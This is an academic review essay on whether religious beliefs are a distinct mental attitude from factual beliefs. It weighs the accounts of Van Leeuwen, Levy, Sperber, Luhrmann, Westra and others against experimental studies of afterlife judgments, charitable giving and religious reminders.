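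To avoid settling the matter by definition, researchers need a way to identify a person's attitude toward an idea before they know whether she acts on it. They could ask whether she thinks acting on the idea makes someone a better person, as a measure of reverence, and time how quickly she recalls and understands it, as a measure of fluency. They could then test which measure predicts her behavior outside religious settings. If reverence made a difference among ideas that were equally easy to process, fluency could not be the whole explanation.

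Van Leeuwen made three predictions of his own:

- Religious communities will commonly have special places and times, such as shrines and holy days, that activate their credences.
- Religious people won't confuse the physical nature of sacred objects with the identities they give them. People who sacrifice meat to an ancestor, for example, won't expect him to turn up and eat it.
- Brain recordings will eventually distinguish the two attitudes. Fondevila and colleagues (2015) had already found that the brain processes sentences about supernatural beings more like metaphors than like literal statements.

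All three could have turned out otherwise, so the theory is open to refutation. But they don't separate it from its rivals very well. People hold ordinary factual beliefs about wars and still build memorials to them, because reminders are useful. Someone who sacrifices meat to her ancestors may not expect them to appear, because she believes they take only the spirit of the meat. The brain recordings compared sentences with different contents, so they can't show that the attitudes differed.

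In a 2016 commentary, the psychologist Konrad Talmont-Kaminski proposed a more direct test. He pointed out that some rituals have practical aims. People who dance for rain can see whether it rains, and they need to infer from the details of the dance whether it should work. Their beliefs about the dance therefore seem to respond to evidence and support inference. Van Leeuwen can answer that these are factual beliefs about a religious subject. Talmont-Kaminski accepts that this may be true, but warns that it invites the "no true Scotsman" move, in which someone protects a generalisation by refusing to count any exception.

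He would settle the matter by taking a representative sample of attitudes, measuring how strongly each attitude shows each of Van Leeuwen's properties, and checking whether the attitudes form two clusters. Researchers would have to do this in many cultures, in case the clusters appear only in rich, secularized societies. Van Leeuwen had given reasons why the properties might go together but had offered no such survey to show that they do.

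### How much the idea contains

Levy relies less on fluency in his later work. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), his short commentary on Van Leeuwen's book, claims that content, not attitude, explains many, though far from all, of the cases in which religious people don't act or infer as believers would. This is consistent with the subtitle of his 2017 paper, which states that content doesn't correlate with context sensitivity, because there he meant that whether a belief is about religion doesn't predict how sensitive it is to context. His later explanation depends instead on whether the content is clear and detailed enough to use, and a belief on any subject can be vague.

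*Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy 2024) builds on Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps. A pirate's treasure map with the instruction "30 paces from the big palm tree" is hard to follow, but it is still a map. Many people's belief in evolution is like this. They may object to a politician for being a creationist, yet see nothing wrong with a claim that assumes viruses have purposes. On Levy's view, they believe in evolution but don't know enough about it to see what it implies.

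He thinks most Christians are in the same position with the Trinity. Someone who can't say what it means for God to be three persons in one can't tell what she should do differently because of it. She can infer little except that anyone who denies the Trinity is a heretic.

Van Leeuwen accused other theorists of the "factual belief fallacy", drawing conclusions about the mind while ignoring the many ordinary, mostly accurate beliefs people have. Levy replies with the "factual belief fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that every genuine belief must behave like the ordinary ones.

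Levy does accept that people sometimes mistake an imagining for a belief. He calls the result a shmelief, and thinks it usually begins as play. People enjoy looking for clues to a conspiracy, for instance, and some become so absorbed that they forget they are playing. An attitude is likely to be a shmelief only if it is sincere and fairly stable, and the person often fails to act on it or revise it even when it is plain to her what she should do. Some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory meet this last condition, but belief in the Trinity doesn't, because its implications aren't plain to the believer.

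Levy concludes that we should expect people to act rarely on complicated ideas that they take on trust, so their inaction isn't good evidence of a different attitude. He leaves open whether some religious attitudes are shmeliefs. His argument seems right for the Trinity, but it is harder to apply to the belief that God sees everything, which a child can understand. Levy concedes that this belief is a better candidate for a shmelief, and suggests that it competes with an intuitive picture of God as someone with a limited view. That may be true, but it is a different explanation, based on a conflict between two ideas rather than the vagueness of one.

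So the most telling cases would be religious attitudes with clear contents that people still don't act on. Van Leeuwen (2025) replies to Aaron Meskin and Jonathan Weinberg, Joshua Mugg, and Ema Sullivan-Bissett in a *Philosophia* symposium on his book. Judging by its title, the reply is about credences that are clear in content, differ from factual beliefs and don't move people to act. Such a case would rule out vagueness as the explanation for the inaction. But it wouldn't be enough to show that the person has a different attitude, since she might have forgotten the idea or wanted something else more.

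Konrad Szocik appeals to content in another way. He argues that believers treat God as being as real as anything else, and that their beliefs differ from factual beliefs only in being about something outside space and time, which nobody can perceive. That would explain why evidence seldom overturns belief in God. It explains less about the belief that the Earth is a few thousand years old, because people can test that belief by examining rocks.

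Van Leeuwen (2025), in *Capturing Cognitive Flexibility*, replied that his theory allows for believers like those Szocik describes. One person may factually believe that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, saw the angel Moroni, while another holds the same idea as a religious credence.

### Taking someone's word for it

The psychologist Joseph Sommer, in his article *In the Mind or in the World?*, looks for the difference outside the mind. According to Levy's reply, *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Sommer distinguishes beliefs by where their evidence lies. Anyone in the kitchen can check whether there is milk in the fridge, but the evidence about the economy, or about God, is spread across many places and people, and nobody has more than a small part of it.

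Sommer uses this to explain several things that splitters attribute to a second attitude. People disagree about religion because they have different parts of the evidence. They keep their beliefs in the face of a good argument because they assume it has an answer, perhaps one known to an expert they trust. And if the evidence for a belief is far away, the cues to act on it may be too, which would explain why people act on their religion mainly where something reminds them of it.

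Levy agrees with Sommer that there is one kind of belief, but thinks distance matters less than trust. His best examples are cases where all the evidence is in front of us and we still need an expert. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty, and offers a chance to switch. The remaining door has a two-in-three chance of hiding the prize, because the first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right and the host's action doesn't change that. Yet most people think switching makes no difference.

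When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this, more than 10,000 people, some with doctorates in mathematics, wrote to tell her she was wrong. They had all the evidence but would have done better to take her word for it. When it is sensible to take an expert's word, it is also sensible not to change one's mind at every objection, since the expert has probably heard it already.

Religious believers could be relying on their priests as people rely on experts. Van Leeuwen had treated obedience to special authorities as a mark of religious credence, but Levy points out that we rely on doctors in much the same way, and that Van Leeuwen dropped this mark in his 2023 book. Levy also links trust to vagueness, because people often take from an expert only the bare claim that something is true, which gives them little to act on.

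Talmont-Kaminski reaches a similar explanation from what religion does for a society. When a stranger tells us where the petrol station is, we can check the message, by asking whether one is likely to be there, or the messenger, by asking whether he would know. If we believe him and he is wrong, we don't get petrol. But belief in a god who punishes cheats can make people honest even if it is false, so a community benefits if its members check the messenger and don't check whether the message is true. Talmont-Kaminski thinks this accounts for most of the differences that Van Leeuwen noticed. However, the threat of punishment works only on people who take it seriously, so he concludes that credences can't be very different from beliefs.

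Van Leeuwen replied in 2024 that Levy's explanation, which relies on trust in testimony, leaves out group identity. On Levy's view, a woman who believes her pastor about the talking snake in Eden is doing the same thing as a student who believes her astronomy professor about E = mc². Van Leeuwen thinks the woman is departing from rational thought in order to belong. He calls this being "p-irrational", where "p" stands for "purposeful".

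Van Leeuwen supports his view with the story of Doubting Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he saw Jesus. Jesus told him that those who believed without seeing were blessed. According to Van Leeuwen, Jesus was urging Thomas to believe in a different way altogether, not to rely on indirect evidence. But the story can easily be read as advice to rely on indirect evidence. In John's Gospel, the other disciples had already told Thomas that they had seen Jesus, so his fault may have been that he didn't trust them.

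Some theorists accept that belonging matters but do not posit a second attitude. They hold that people have genuine beliefs whose function is to signal loyalty. Levy notes that this would explain why such beliefs resist evidence, but not why people fail to act on them.

### Do people mean what they say?

People sometimes fail to act on a belief they profess because they never sincerely held it. Levy takes this possibility seriously, and there is survey evidence for it. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Trump voters picked the photograph of Trump's, though it was plainly smaller. Presumably they were expressing support for their side.

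Levy and his colleagues asked people whether the Canadian armed forces were secretly breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 who said yes, 68% also said that global warming was a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who said no. Many people who endorse conspiracy theories in surveys may therefore be joking. But these studies were about politics and conspiracy theories. Someone who gets up before dawn every day to pray isn't joking, so insincerity probably explains much less about religion.

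The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne think that most religious people are entirely sincere. In *Disbelief in belief* (2016), whose abstract Coyne posted in *I'm a philosopher!* (2015), they accuse Van Leeuwen of ignoring a wealth of evidence that religion motivates behaviour. They agree that religious beliefs are often incoherent and that believers protect them from refutation. But they find the same features in irrational beliefs generally, and take them as signs that people hold the beliefs as factual. This is somewhat plausible, since people don't usually make excuses for a story they know to be fiction. Boudry and Coyne suspect that secular people deny that anyone believes such things because they can't imagine doing so themselves.

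Van Leeuwen's reply, *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, accused Boudry and Coyne of recognising only two kinds of religious person. The faker is like a priest who has become an atheist but still plays the part to keep his job. The fanatic acts on his doctrines in every setting, as the hijackers of September 11 seem to have done. Van Leeuwen worked out the implications of Boudry and Coyne's claim that extremism lies at the centre of religion, not at its fringe.

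Surveys suggest that roughly half of the world's 1.6 billion Muslims say the Qur'an should be read literally. Half of those, or 400 million, are men. If even 5% of them factually believed that martyrdom would bring them 72 virgins in paradise, there would be 20 million potential martyrs. In 2014, the worst year on record at the time, there were 545 suicide attacks.

Coyne objected that he and Boudry had never claimed that believers must be either fakers or fanatics, and Coyne (2016) lists a second reply titled *Fakers, fanatics, and false dilemmas*. By Van Leeuwen's own account, Coyne and Boudry had allowed that religious credence might describe some liberal churchgoers, and had said that belief isn't uniform. The dilemma does seem too strict. Van Leeuwen also holds that people usually don't notice the difference between their credences and their factual beliefs, so a sincere "I really believe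 it" fits both views.

The numbers are strong evidence that the hijackers' state of mind was not typical, but they don't show that other Muslims have a different attitude to the same doctrine. A man who reads the Qur'an literally can believe something different from what the hijackers believed, for example that it forbids suicide, or that killing bystanders is murder and not martyrdom. He can also be sure of paradise but want different things from the hijackers, such as to stay with his children.

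## Other ways of dividing belief

Several theorists agree with Van Leeuwen that religious and factual beliefs work differently, but they place the difference elsewhere, such as in how the mind stores an idea or in how other people treat the person who professes it.

### Beliefs inside other beliefs

In August 1969, Dan Sperber was living among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia when an old man called Filate asked him to kill a dragon. Filate said it lived at most two days' walk away and had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck. He was neither senile nor drunk. Sperber never found out what Filate was thinking, but guessed that a trader had told him about the animal and that he was repeating what people who knew better had reportedly said.

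Sperber's theory of such cases starts from two abilities that people plainly have. They can store information and act on it, and they can think about ideas they don't share. If Mary knows that Peter believes the Earth is flat, the idea of a flat Earth is in her mind, but only as part of a thought about Peter, so she won't use it to plan a voyage.

Sperber calls a belief intuitive if the mind stores it directly as information about the world. A person uses it freely as a premise and needn't know why she holds it. A reflective belief is one she holds inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "the priest, who is reliable about these things, says that p" or "there is a proof that p". She holds the outer belief intuitively. Since it implies that p is true, she will sincerely say that p, but she doesn't automatically reason from p or act on it.

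Sperber grants that people who trust the priest will often believe p outright. If a railway employee tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, you may well come to believe just that, and months later forget who told you. But Sperber thinks people can't do this with every idea. Bob hears from his Sunday school teacher that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows all the words, but has only the vaguest notion of what it would mean for the three to be one, so he can't form the thought he would need to store. He can still store the thought that the statement must be true, whatever it means.

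So a person can be completely sincere about a doctrine that guides very little of what she does. Levy would say that she doesn't know what the doctrine implies. Sperber also explains what she has in her mind instead, and why a half-understood idea doesn't confuse the rest of her thinking. His explanation doesn't rely on reverence or group loyalty. She can also be perfectly rational, provided she has good reason to trust her teacher.

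Sperber's category of reflective beliefs doesn't separate religious belief from factual belief. It includes the Trinity, but also Fermat's last theorem and the prime factors of 9,139, which most of us could find only by painstaking calculation. Sperber calls the category fuzzy. A mathematician's belief in a theorem is reflective, yet it responds to argument and she builds on it all the time, so we can't infer that a belief will go unused outside church just because it is reflective. The argument about Bob also doesn't extend to a clear idea such as "God is watching". Sperber allows that people can hold well-understood ideas reflectively too, but he would need some other reason why they hold this one that way.

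A person can even hold the same idea in both ways. The sixth-century monk Cosmas had travelled widely, and Sperber assumes that he took the flatness of the Earth for granted whenever he thought about his journeys. Cosmas also used Scripture to argue that the Earth was flat. If Sperber is right, citing an authority for an idea doesn't show that a believer lacks an ordinary belief with the same content.

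The anthropologist Maurice Bloch disputes the claim about obscure ideas. According to *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, he argued that such beliefs can be intuitive. Sperber admits in his post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* that neither man has convinced the other. Bloch's position has some appeal, because a woman who has heard people talk about the ancestors all her life may never have thought of their presence as something anybody told her.

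Another anthropologist, Sharp (1987), objected in *Giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs* that Sperber's approach reduces such beliefs to the workings of a computer-like brain. This barely weakens Sperber's 1997 argument, which needs to assume only that there are limits to what a person can represent at any given time.

### The work of keeping God real

Bob needs only a teacher he trusts, but the evangelicals whom the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied in Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area had the Bible, their pastors and firm convictions, and still worried that they didn't believe enough. In *The Faith Frame*, Luhrmann (2018) reports that they said nothing was impossible for God but never asked him to write their term papers. They tried to read the Bible every day, thought they should pray for at least half an hour, and repeatedly told her that their faith would wither if they didn't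 do these things. She writes that they "never said any of those things about the kitchen table."

On her account, they were trying to sustain a faith frame, the set of memories, expectations and images that come up when someone calls God to mind, and that the person then uses in thinking and acting. Unlike the everyday frame, the faith frame isn't always relevant. A bus driver knows where to turn left. If he is Muslim, he may also think that a good Muslim would wait longer at this stop than the company likes, so that an elderly woman can catch the bus.

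Luhrmann thinks her approach has much in common with Van Leeuwen's, and she also compares faith to play. But children pretend without much effort, so if faith were just like play, it ought to be easy. She says faith is harder because a believer is making a serious claim about the world and keeps noticing things that seem to contradict it, such as crops rotting and children dying.

Luhrmann uses this to explain why religions spend so much on buildings, music, experts and ritual, and why a person's conviction can rise and fall from week to week. In *How God Becomes Real*, she also argues that the effort changes the people who make it, which helps explain why faith lasts.

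It also leads her to expect that people will find a loving god harder to believe in than a spirit they fear, because a spirit that ruins harvests fits what they see around them. At a conference in Finland in 2016, she heard about villagers in two places who refused to say that malignant spirits were real but couldn't ignore them. These reports are suggestive, but nobody had measured how much effort the villagers or the evangelicals had to make. The reports are also a problem for the faith frame as a general account, because if people can't ignore a feared spirit even when they try, they don't seem to be making an effort to enter a frame.

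Effort is hard to interpret. People hire trainers and set alarms to make themselves exercise, even though they don't doubt that exercise is good for them. Much of what the evangelicals struggled with, such as finding time to pray or not yelling at their children, could be like that. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, whom Luhrmann quotes, argues that if a ritual to cure a cold takes a whole night and 10,000 verses, the participants can hardly think that spirits are easy to reach. But people have gone to great trouble to get an audience with a king without doubting that he existed. Luhrmann's best evidence is that some believers worked at feeling that God was there at all, a kind of effort that people who struggle to exercise don't need.

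### Keeping track of one another

Other people can see who prays and who doesn't, and they react. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Evan Westra starts from those reactions. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is out. If she came back and went straight to the box, we would conclude that she had known where the marble was. George, a follower of QAnon, tells a reporter after the 2020 election that Donald Trump is still running the government. If George admitted to the reporter that Trump wasn't in charge, his fellow followers would probably accuse him of disloyalty.

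Westra concludes that people have two concepts of belief. They use the epistemic concept to keep track of what others take to be true, mainly so that they can predict what those others will do. They use the symbolic concept to keep track of where others stand. Someone who professes a symbolic belief signals that she accepts her community's norms. The community then holds her to them, and scorns her as a hypocrite if her profession turns out to be false. (Some of the evidence comes from studies of how people use the words "think" and "believe".)

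Van Leeuwen and Levy focus mostly on the believer, while Westra's proposal explains the behaviour of the people around the believer. It also predicts that outsiders who don't know a community's signals will tend to mistake its symbolic beliefs for epistemic ones and conclude that its members are ignorant, irrational or dishonest.

But Westra stays more or less neutral on whether George's state of mind is of a different kind from Sally's, and two concepts can apply to one kind of thing, as "weed" and "wild flower" can apply to the same plant. Westra argues that people would have developed two concepts in either case, because both sides agree that some beliefs guide action less, and resist evidence more, than others. That is plausible, so the existence of the two concepts only weakly supports either side. The proposal also explains less about a woman who prays alone and tells nobody. Westra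 does suggest that social pressure to profess a belief convincingly can create habits of thought, which might explain her case if she learned to pray in a congregation.

### Commitments that inquiry takes for granted

A woman building a wall counts her bricks to find out whether she has enough to finish it. She takes for granted that there is a world with bricks in it and that her eyes can detect them. In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared commitments like these to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. As Van Leeuwen explains the idea, a person has no more basic evidence for a hinge, it seems silly to doubt it, and her evidence for other things makes sense only within the framework it provides.

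The philosophers Alberto Cavallarin and Hans Van Eyghen argue that what Van Leeuwen calls religious credence is the attitude people have to their hinges. On their view, any belief can become a hinge if it is central enough to someone's outlook, including "God does not exist" and "only matter exists". They hold that less central religious beliefs, such as those about the lives of the apostles, respond to evidence much as other beliefs do. They also deny that core commitments stop guiding people outside religious settings. If a doctrine seldom seems to guide anyone, that may be because it is seldom relevant, just as a man seldom needs his belief that his name is Neil.

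This explains why committed atheists can be as hard to move as committed Christians, without suggesting that either group is doing anything like make-believe. As Cavallarin and Van Eyghen read him, Van Leeuwen thinks that religious people are generally rational because they keep their credences apart from the rest of their thinking. That defends the people but not their beliefs. Treating religious commitments as hinges may defend the beliefs as well, because all reasoning has to start somewhere. Crispin Wright has argued that we are entitled to trust a hinge as long as we have no reason to think our trust misplaced, and Annalisa Coliva has argued that trusting certain hinges is part of being rational. If a religious commitment is a hinge, then, it might be reasonable to hold it without evidence.

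These arguments probably don't extend to religious doctrines. Coliva applies hers to very few hinges, mainly the existence of an external world, which everyone has to take for granted to investigate anything. People don't need a view about the Trinity to carry out an ordinary investigation such as counting bricks.

In his 2025 reply, Van Leeuwen proposed that a claim is a hinge for someone only if she has no system of ideas that she finds plausible and from which she could doubt it. He fully believes his front door is locked, but he can easily make sense of its being unlocked, so that belief isn't a hinge. "God exists" might meet this condition for some people, though many believers say they struggle with doubt. He thinks "demons exist" fails it for the vast majority, and the story of Jonah's three days in the whale clearly fails it. He also cites the anthropologist Jon Bialecki, who found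 that members of the Vineyard, a charismatic church, describe the same event sometimes as prophecy and sometimes as intuition. People who can switch to the secular description have a system of ideas from which they could doubt the religious one.

The test shows that many religious beliefs aren't hinges in Wittgenstein's sense. Cavallarin and Van Eyghen use "hinge" more loosely, for beliefs so central to a person that she treats them as settled, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. And a belief that fails the test isn't necessarily a credence. If a woman's hinge is that every word of the Bible is true, she may accept the story of Jonah because it follows from that, just as she accepts other consequences of her beliefs.

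### Matching a profile

Perhaps a believer's state consists only in how she tends to act, think and feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has reviewed Van Leeuwen's book, defends a view of this sort. On his dispositional account, to believe something is to match well enough the profile of dispositions that people associate with believing it. The profile for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when you want a beer, and being surprised to find none. A man who keeps quiet about the beer because his thirsty brother-in-law is visiting still believes it's there, since he has an obvious reason to depart from the profile.

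Someone who matches only part of a profile, with no such excuse, may be in between believing and not believing. A woman might be lively and talkative at work but hardly speak at home. Once we have described how she behaves in each place, there may be nothing left to find out about whether she is outgoing. In the same way, a man who says that God sees everything, takes comfort in it and cheats on his expenses needn't have a second attitude. He matches the profile in some respects and not in others. Being in between differs from being 50% confident, because he may feel no doubt at all.

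The dispositional account handles mixed cases easily, but it describes them without explaining them. That might be enough if people fell short of the profile in unrelated ways. But if many believers lacked the same group of dispositions and regularly had others in their place, such as treating the idea as sacred, that pattern would need an explanation. A dispositionalist could even call it a second profile and name it religious credence, so the account doesn't rule out the two-attitude view. That view depends on whether the properties cluster, which Talmont-Kaminski wanted researchers to measure.

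### The wafer

A Catholic at Mass says that the wafer is the body of Christ, though it tastes like bread to her. Her Church teaches that the substance of the bread changes while its look and taste stay the same. If she understands the teaching, she expects to taste bread, so the taste alone doesn't show that she is insincere or confused. The views differ over how she holds the doctrine while she tastes the wafer.

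| View | How she holds that the wafer is Christ's body | How the taste of bread fits in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two attitudes (Van Leeuwen) | As a religious credence, alongside her factual beliefs about the wafer | Her factual beliefs register the taste, and her credence doesn't have to answer to it |
| One attitude (Levy) | As an ordinary belief that she takes on trust and only partly understands | She can't work out from the doctrine that it should taste of anything else |
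| Reflective belief (Sperber) | Inside the belief that her Church, which she trusts, says so | She stores the taste directly as a fact, and the doctrine stays in its wrapping |
| Faith frame (Luhrmann) | In a frame of mind that the Mass helps her to enter | Her everyday frame is still at work, so it takes effort to feel that Christ is present |
| Symbolic belief (Westra) | Other Catholics treat her words as a commitment to the community, and her private attitude could be of either kind | Nobody in her parish takes her words as a prediction about the taste |
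| Hinges (Cavallarin and Van Eyghen) | As something she takes for granted, if it is central to her outlook | She interprets the taste in the light of the doctrine and doesn't count it as evidence against it |
| Dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | By matching some or all of the profile: she says it, kneels, and would be upset if someone dropped the wafer | It counts against her believing only if the profile includes expecting some other taste |

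## Do religious beliefs guide action only in religious settings?

Many religious people act on a doctrine at some times and ignore it at others. Most defenders of the views in that table start from this observation, though they disagree about what goes on in a believer's mind. Van Leeuwen explains it by proposing that religious credences guide people mainly in worship, ritual and situations that test their religious identity. His evidence includes interviews about the dead and studies of when people give to charity or resist temptation.

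### What the dead can do

The Vezo live by fishing on the west coast of Madagascar and go to great lengths to keep their ancestors happy. For *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, Astuti and Harris (2008) interviewed 56 young people aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults in one Vezo village. Half of each group heard about Rampy, who fell ill and died. The other half heard about Rapeto, an elder with many descendants, whose family built him a tomb. Everyone then answered seven questions about the dead man's body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven about his mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name.

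On average, people who heard about the corpse said that about 12 of the 14 functions had stopped, while people who heard about the tomb said that about 10 had. After the corpse story, 35% of adults and 46% of the younger group said that every function had stopped, compared with 17% and 4% after the tomb story.

Van Leeuwen opened his 2014 paper with this study, which he took to suggest that a ritual setting switches the Vezo to a special class of beliefs that largely don't guide what they do elsewhere. But everyone in the study was answering an anthropologist's questions, not taking part in a ritual, and only the story differed. Each person also heard just one story, so the study can't show anyone changing their answers. The difference was modest, since most adults who heard about the corpse still said that some function continued.

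The two groups may even have been answering different questions. The interviewer described Rapeto as "over there at the tombs", where there is both a decaying body and, for the Vezo, an ancestor. A woman thinking of the body will say that he can't hear, but if she is thinking of the ancestor, she may say that he can. She could believe all the time, and in the same matter-of-fact way, that the body can't hear and the ancestor can.

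Astuti and Harris describe something similar at Vezo funerals. People wash a dead woman's body in cold water because "it can't feel anything", and yank at her tangled hair. Before the coffin is nailed down, they make her children look at her and tell them never to call her name again, in case she comes back. This fits Van Leeuwen's two maps, but it fits equally well with people holding two ordinary beliefs, one about the body and one about the spirit.

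Everyday life among the Vezo is harder for Van Leeuwen to explain than the interviews are. Vezo adults consider their ancestors' wishes when they decide what to eat, whom to marry and where to build a house. They tell the ancestors before setting off on a journey, and they expect to fall ill if they break a taboo. Astuti reports in *Ancestors and the afterlife*, however, that not all Vezo believe the spirit survives death. Van Leeuwen could reply that building a house becomes a religious setting when people consider their ancestors' wishes. But if every situation where the ancestors matter is a religious setting, then the belief guides action wherever it is relevant, which is how he describes factual belief. He needs a way to identify religious settings that doesn't depend on whether people are acting on their religious beliefs.

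### From Madrid to 24 countries

The Vezo study built on one that Harris and Giménez (2005) carried out with children aged 7 and 11 at secular schools in Madrid. The children heard a story in which either a doctor or a priest explained a grandparent's death. After the doctor's version they said most functions had stopped, and after the priest's version they said some continued, especially mental ones. The older children showed this pattern more clearly than the younger ones. So children seem to learn to think of death religiously, or at least get better at doing so, after they have grasped the biology.

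Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Body Survive Death?*, put similar questions to 228 people aged 7 to 70, half of them in Austin, Texas, and half on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. In one story, a man called David had a stroke and died in hospital. In the other, he died with his grandchildren around him and "is now with God". After the hospital story, people said that about a seventh of David's functions still worked, compared with almost half after the religious story.

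This effect is much larger than the one in Madagascar, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of it. Every question began either "Now that David is dead" or "Now that David is with God". Anyone who accepts the second opening has already granted that David still exists in some form.

People's answers also depended on what their religion had taught them. After the religious story, the Americans said that more of David's mental functions than his bodily ones continued (3.8 out of 7 against 2.4), while people on Tanna said that more of his bodily functions did (4.0 against 3.0). Almost everyone in the Tanna sample was Presbyterian, and Watson-Jones and colleagues had expected belief in the resurrection of the body to make a difference there. One islander, asked whether David feels hungry, said there is plenty of food in heaven. This person was working out what heaven must be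 like for David, not just repeating a formula.

None of these experiments had a group that heard neither kind of story, so they can't show whether the religious story activates a belief or the medical one suppresses it. Bek and Lock (2011), in *Afterlife beliefs*, did include such a group. Adults read about a death after a prompt that brought biology to mind, after an emotional prompt, or after no prompt. The biological prompt made them less likely to attribute certain states to the dead person, and the emotional one made no difference. These adults seem to have relied on a belief in some kind of survival unless they were prompted to think about biology. This is a problem for the view that the belief needs a religious setting to become active. The starting point may vary between populations, though. *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, a cross-cultural study, concludes that people's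 default judgement is that the mind stops when the body dies.

The best test of the effect is a much larger study, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, by Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, including Levy. They questioned 10,195 adults in 24 countries, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read about Bill, whose grandmother had died. Either a doctor told him that she was dead, or a priest or other religious figure told him that she was with God. Participants then said whether she could still be hungry, hear Bill's voice or have a working brain, and whether she still loved him, wanted to talk to him and knew his favourite food.

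The religious version raised the probability of a "yes" by about 10 percentage points. The effect appeared in every country except Morocco, where the result was unclear. Religious wording almost certainly changes what people say about the dead, but it is less clear that it does so by activating a religious attitude. If it did, the effect should be larger among religious people, who have such an attitude to activate, but Hoogeveen and colleagues found no substantial evidence of this. They suggest that some participants were playing along with the story, as one might with a fairy tale. An atheist can do this too, saying what is true of a grandmother who is "with God" without believing that she is.

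Belief in an afterlife also often seemed to have little effect on people's answers. About a fifth of the participants said they believed in life after death at least somewhat, yet answered "no" to all six questions. Some of them may have had a stricter idea of who or what survives, and others may not have been paying attention. The answers also grouped differently across countries. People in most countries treated hearing as more like loving than like being hungry, but people in India and China didn't, and Huang and colleagues (2013) had already found differences of this kind. A single score for "the mind continues" may therefore not mean the same thing everywhere.

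### The call to prayer

Van Leeuwen's claim is about how people act, which interviews can't show directly. His most striking example comes from the markets of Marrakech, where the call to prayer sounds five times a day. A researcher asked 63 Muslim shopkeepers to choose between three options: keep 20 dirhams (a little over $2) and give nothing to charity, keep 10 and have 30 go to charity, or keep nothing and have 60 go to charity. All 17 men who chose while the call was sounding gave the full 60. Of the 46 who chose at other times, 27 (59%) did.

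Van Leeuwen emphasises how quickly the effect seems to fade, because fewer than half of the men who chose in the 20 minutes after a call gave the full amount. But only 12 men chose in that period, and only two of them in its first ten minutes, so the effect could easily last for several minutes without the study detecting it. The figures also imply that at least 22 of the other 34 men, or about 65%, gave the full 60. The men who had just heard the call were therefore less generous than the men who had heard it longer ago, which is the opposite of what a fading influence would produce, though with only 12 men in the first group the difference is probably due to chance.

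The difference between the call to prayer and the rest of the day is more convincing. But even outside the call, 42 of the 46 men gave something, and most gave up all the money. If they were generous because of their religion, it was guiding them outside the call too.

Having someone else there made no detectable difference to what the men gave, which counts against the idea that they wanted to look pious in front of the researcher or the neighbours who had often gathered to watch. So does another experiment with Muslim donors. In *On the Norms of Charitable Giving in Islam*, Lambarraa and Riener used instructions in Arabic or French to make Islamic values more or less prominent. When those values were prominent, making the donations anonymous raised the share of people who gave from 59% to 77%. People who only wanted to seem pious would have given less when nobody could see.

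### Sundays and reminders

Christians seem to show a weekly version of the same pattern. According to Van Leeuwen, Edelman (2009) found that people in predominantly Christian American states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays, but more during the rest of the week. Van Leeuwen argues that someone who factually believed that God is always watching would look at less pornography every day. Malhotra also found that Christians bidding in an online auction were more likely to respond to an appeal "for charity" on a Sunday.

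Religious beliefs may also guide action outside religious settings. Without their beliefs, religious people might look at even more pornography on a Tuesday, and comparing Christian states with other states can't rule that out. The people in a Christian state who look at pornography also may not be the ones who go to church. Sundays also differ from other days in ways that have little to do with anyone's attitude to doctrine. People who spend the day at church and with their families have less time alone, and they may be more relaxed when someone asks them for money.

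Many Christians also have a religious reason to behave differently on Sundays, because they think God set the day apart. A man who held this as a factual belief might well think that a sin was worse on a Sunday and put it off until Monday. The same belief would guide him all week, even though he behaved differently on Sundays.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers decide who gets a reminder of religion. Shariff and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 93 such experiments and concluded that religious reminders make believers more generous but don't reliably affect non-believers. This is better evidence for an effect of belief than the grandmother study, in which playing along could explain the answers.

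But some of the field's best-known findings have not held up. In one early experiment, people who unscrambled sentences containing words such as "divine" gave more money to a stranger. Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated it with a plan registered in advance and found no such effect. In another, students who had to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test, but Verschuere and colleagues (2018) found no reduction in cheating when they repeated the experiment in many laboratories. The average from 2015 isn't secure either, because combining studies can exaggerate an effect if journals mostly publish successes. Of the findings Van Leeuwen relies on, the change in what people say about the dead is well established, while the changes in how people act are plausible but rest on much weaker evidence.

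### The physicist and the playground

Suppose the behavioural findings are roughly right, and a believer who thinks of herself as watched by God is more honest in church than at the office. We can see how well Levy's and Van Leeuwen's explanations each fit her case.

Levy's physicist, who can't calculate fast enough to catch a ball, is a poor model for her, because "God is watching" is as easy to think at the office as in church. Van Leeuwen asked Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist whose research on fluency Levy cites, about the shopkeepers. Oppenheimer didn't think it plausible that an idea would become hard to process so soon after the call to prayer ended.

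Levy has another reply besides the physicist, because fluency also includes how easily an idea comes to mind. An idea can be easy to understand and still not come to mind. People who know they're out of milk, for example, often walk past the shop without thinking of it. Van Leeuwen argues that because the call to prayer brings God to mind so easily, the idea must have been intuitive all along. That seems right about understanding the idea, but it doesn't follow that the shopkeepers were thinking about God before the call began.

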